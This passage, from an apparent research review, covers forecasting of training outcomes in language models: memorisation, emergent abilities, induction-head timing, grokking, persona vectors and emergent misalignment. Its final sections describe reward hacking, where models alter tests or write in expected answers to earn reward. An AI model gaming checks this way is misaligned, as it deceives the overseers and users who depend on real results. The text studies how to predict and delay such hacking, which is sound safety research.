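These predictions were made after the Pythia models had finished training. Knowing the outcome could not have improved them, though, because the rule has no parameters to fit. It only assumes that the large model will memorise whatever the model trained with less compute memorised.

A developer who acts on such a forecast may also change which of the remaining passages the model memorises. According to Barez and colleagues, Borkar and colleagues (2025) found that deleting some personal information from the training data can make a model memorise more of what remains. Adding one person's information made the model memorise about 7.5 times as much of other people's information. The developer would therefore need a new forecast after removing the flagged passages.

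### Abilities that appear suddenly

Extending a curve fails when an ability stays near chance level in every small model and appears only in larger ones. Snell and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Barez and colleagues, addressed this problem with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and more fine-tuning data makes it appear in weaker models still. They measured this shift in small models and fitted an "emergence law" to it, which they used to estimate when the ability would appear without fine-tuning. Using only small models, they could predict whether an ability would have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

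Predicting results at four times the compute is not enough for a developer who plans a tenfold increase. The developer must also name the ability in advance and have data for it, so the method can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

For induction heads, researchers have tried to predict the timing from the training settings alone. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models with 50 to 350 million weights and also analysed Pythia models with up to 7 billion. They varied the batch size B (the number of sequences in each update) and the context size C (the number of tokens in each sequence). In each run, they tracked how strongly the best head attended to the token it would need to copy, and took the first bend in that curve as the moment when induction heads emerged. A regression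 gave

number of updates ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Model size made no significant difference. With a context of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts that induction heads will form after about 2,800 updates at a batch size of 16 and after about 780 at a batch size of 512. The larger batch requires fewer updates but more text, about 407 million tokens instead of 46 million.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986, which probably overstates how well the formula would forecast a new run. The correlation appears to come from the same runs the researchers used to fit the formula. It is also higher because the number of tokens is the number of updates times B times C, so the prediction and the observation share the factor B times C, which the experimenters chose and which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. Even a rule that induction heads always form after 1,000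 updates would probably have given a high correlation. Better evidence comes from six combinations of settings that the researchers repeated with three seeds, where the timing varied little.

The formula leaves out the content of the text, which affects whether induction heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text, controlling how often an earlier token reappeared and how often the same token followed it as before. When 10% of tokens were repeats, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 10% or 20% of the time. When it followed only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however common repeats were.

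The effect of context length also depends on the task. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads generally formed earlier with longer contexts in natural text. Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in an artificial recall task, probably because a longer context makes the right token harder to find.

A developer could apply the formula before training starts, but fitting it required very early checkpoints from other runs. Apart from their own models, Aoyama and colleagues found only Pythia suitable. The first checkpoint of OLMo, another open model family, comes after 4 billion tokens, when induction heads have probably already formed.

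### Warnings from inside the network

Extending a curve also fails when a mechanism forms while behaviour stays flat. In another 2025 paper, Zucchet and colleagues found that the attention circuits a language model uses to recall facts formed during a plateau in its factual knowledge, which then improved rapidly. Watching the circuits could have given a better forecast than extending the plateau, which would have predicted no change. Syntactic attention likewise appears before the improvement in grammar it supports.

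To use such a warning, an observer has to know what to watch for. Barez and colleagues say that in nearly all of these studies, researchers analysed the completed mechanism first and then looked for it in earlier checkpoints, as Nanda and colleagues did with their progress measures for modular addition. The observer also has to know how developed a mechanism must be before the ability appears. In controlled experiments, Singh and colleagues found that many attention heads developed induction-like behaviour gradually and that their contributions added up to a sudden change in the model. Measuring the heads would have shown steady growth, but not the level at which the ability would appear.

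Grokking is the extreme case, since the loss on unseen examples gives almost no sign that the network will generalise. Theory has been better at predicting whether this will happen than when. According to Barez and colleagues, Varma and colleagues (2023) also explained grokking by weight decay, but took the size of the dataset into account. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, while a general rule needs the same weights however many examples there are. Weight decay therefore favours memorisation below some critical number of examples.

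Varma and colleagues drew two predictions from this theory, rather than from measurements of an early checkpoint. A network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if it trains further on a small enough dataset, and a network trained on close to the critical number of examples should generalise only partly. Their experiments confirmed both. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings about grokking carry over to pretraining large language models.

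Barez and colleagues conclude that researchers have matched changes in the local learning coefficient (LLC) to known events after training, but have not yet used it to predict a transition before it happened. They conclude the same about other internal signals. A fair test would require researchers to decide in advance what change in the LLC counts as an alarm and how soon the transition must follow, and to count the false alarms.

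### Which features will last

Stecher and colleagues tried to predict which dictionary features at step 1,000 of Pythia, less than 1% of the way through training, would be persistent. They fitted a logistic regression to six properties of each feature's firing, such as its strength and how widely it was spread over different tokens. To test the regression, they divided the features into five groups and predicted each group using a regression fitted to the other four.

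The AUC is the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen persistent feature above a randomly chosen feature that isn't persistent. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The reported AUC was 0.80 for Pythia-160M and 0.83 for Pythia-410M.

These scores make the forecasts sound more useful than they would be in practice. In Pythia-160M, only 1.2% of the features at step 1,000 were persistent, or 37 out of about 3,100. With an AUC of 0.80, an average persistent feature ranks below about 600 non-persistent ones. When Stecher and colleagues took the 37 highest-scoring features, only four were persistent. That is nine times as many as expected by chance, but an auditor who relied on the list would miss the other 33 persistent features.

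Features whose firing was spread more widely over different tokens were more likely to survive. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the features in the top quarter for spread survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% in the bottom quarter. A predictor that used only this property achieved most of the accuracy of the full predictor.

The test was retrospective, since the researchers already knew which features had lasted. They also fitted and tested the predictor on features from the same run. When they left out one layer at a time, the AUCs were between 0.74 and 0.79, so the pattern holds across layers. To find out whether it holds across runs, they could fit the predictor on one seed and apply it to step 1,000 of another.

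### Runs that turn out differently

Researchers who forecast from one training run assume that the next run will resemble it. They can check this with PolyPythias, a collection of Pythia models trained with different random seeds. According to Barez and colleagues, van der Wal and colleagues (2025) found that abilities generally emerged at similar stages across these runs and that internal representations developed in similar ways, but a few runs differed substantially from the rest.

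Rare outlier runs matter because a developer usually trains a large model only once. If one run in ten is an outlier, even a developer who could afford ten trial runs would have a 35% chance of seeing no outliers, and the final run would still have a 10% chance of being one.

Averages across runs can also mislead. The position paper by Biderman and colleagues cites evidence that near the point where an ability emerges, runs with different seeds fall into separate clusters. If half the runs score 0% on a test and half score 100%, the average is 50%, but no run scores near that. A forecast in such cases should give the probability of each outcome.

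### Fine-tuning

Someone who fine-tunes a model already has its starting weights, so they can inspect the model before deciding what data to use. One tool for this is the persona vector, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. It is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter users or to make things up. Given a description of the trait in ordinary language, an automated procedure finds the direction by comparing the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't:

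v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

The projection a·v/|v| of a text's activation a onto the persona vector v measures how strongly the text expresses the trait. According to Barez and colleagues, changes in a model's character during fine-tuning correlate strongly with movement along this vector, so developers can monitor them. Projecting the training data onto the vector before fine-tuning can flag datasets, and even single examples, that would induce the trait. Developers can then remove the flagged data, or push the activations along the vector during fine-tuning, which limits how much of the trait the model acquires.

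Similar signals may predict emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Barez and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2026) used persona features in a model's activations to predict whether a fine-tuned model would show emergent misalignment. They also report that Zhang and colleagues (2026) predicted how well aligned a fine-tuned model would be from signals available before fine-tuning began.

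Forecasting is harder to justify for fine-tuning than for pretraining, because a fine-tuning run often takes little enough compute that researchers can carry it out and test the result. A forecast is therefore useful only if it saves time across many candidate datasets or catches something the tests would miss. These methods use the starting model's current activations and the new data, and do not require information about how that model was trained, as one would expect if the training history adds nothing once the weights are known.

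### Reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a model by strengthening the attempts at a task that earn a high reward. Reward hacking is earning the reward without doing the task, for instance by altering the tests that check a program. Abahana and colleagues (2026), whose work Barez and colleagues describe, compared successive checkpoints of language models trained with human feedback. They counted a change as reward hacking if the reward rose while the independently judged quality of the answers fell, and as collapse if both fell. A predictive model fitted to measurements taken during training, including the uncertainty of the reward, the variety of the answers and how far the language model had moved from its starting point, predicted later reward hacking with an AUC of 0.82. How useful that is depends on how common hacking was and how well a simpler rule would do, such as checking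 when reward and quality start to diverge.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, came closer to a prospective forecast. They trained Qwen3 language models on programming problems with a loophole in the tests and predicted the onset of hacking, which they defined as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. Models that hacked more at the start did not reliably reach that point sooner. With the same starting model, the onset also depended on the order of the problems, the step size and the number of attempts at each problem.

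Their simulator doesn't use the target model's weights. It works as follows.

1. For each problem, estimate how often the starting model solves it, hacks it or fails.
2. Draw random attempts with those probabilities, following the planned order of problems.
3. Update the probabilities for all problems, using rules fitted to earlier training runs. The rules allow a hack that succeeds on one problem to make hacking more likely on others.
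4. Continue to the end of the planned run, then repeat the whole simulation 100 times to get a range of onset times.

Training settings matter partly because they affect how likely a rare hack is to occur and how strongly training reinforces it. If a model hacks a problem in 1% of its attempts, the chance of at least one hack is 15% in 16 attempts and 47% in 64. The effect of a hack then depends on the rewards of the other attempts at the same problem. The training algorithm scores each attempt by (reward − average) / standard deviation, taken over all of those attempts. If one hack out of 16 attempts earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the hack scores 3.9. If half of the attempts earn the reward, each of those scores only 1. A rare hack therefore gets its biggest boost on problems that the model can't yet solve. This fits the finding that hacking began earlier when training started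 with easy problems than it did with many other orders, since starting with easy problems groups the hard ones near the end.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights. They tested it on eight training plans for a model with 4 billion weights, and used none of the larger model's runs for fitting. For comparison, they also estimated the onset from five real runs of each plan.

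| | Simulator | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across plans | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The onset varied so much between seeds that the median of five real runs is a noisy estimate. The simulator could do better because its 100 runs average out most of that noise. The rank correlations are uncertain, though, because they are based on only eight plans.

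In a second, prospective experiment, the researchers designed several orders of problems by hand to delay hacking, chose four of them using only the simulator, and then trained real models on those four. On average, hacking began 96.6% later than with four standard orders. Across all eight orders, the predicted and actual onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79. The delay doesn't show how much choosing with the simulator helped, because every candidate had been designed to delay hacking. To measure that, Deng and colleagues would also have to train models on the designs they didn't choose.

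The experiments also show why how common a behaviour is early in training can be a poor predictor of whether it will spread. With one loophole, many early hacks were wrong programs that happened to pass the example tests, and few were programs with the expected answers written in, but the second kind eventually became dominant. The simulator can represent such effects because it learns from earlier runs how each problem influences the others. However, all the runs used the same pool of problems and involved only hacks that a detector could recognise. Nobody knows how well the method would forecast a kind of hacking absent from earlier runs.
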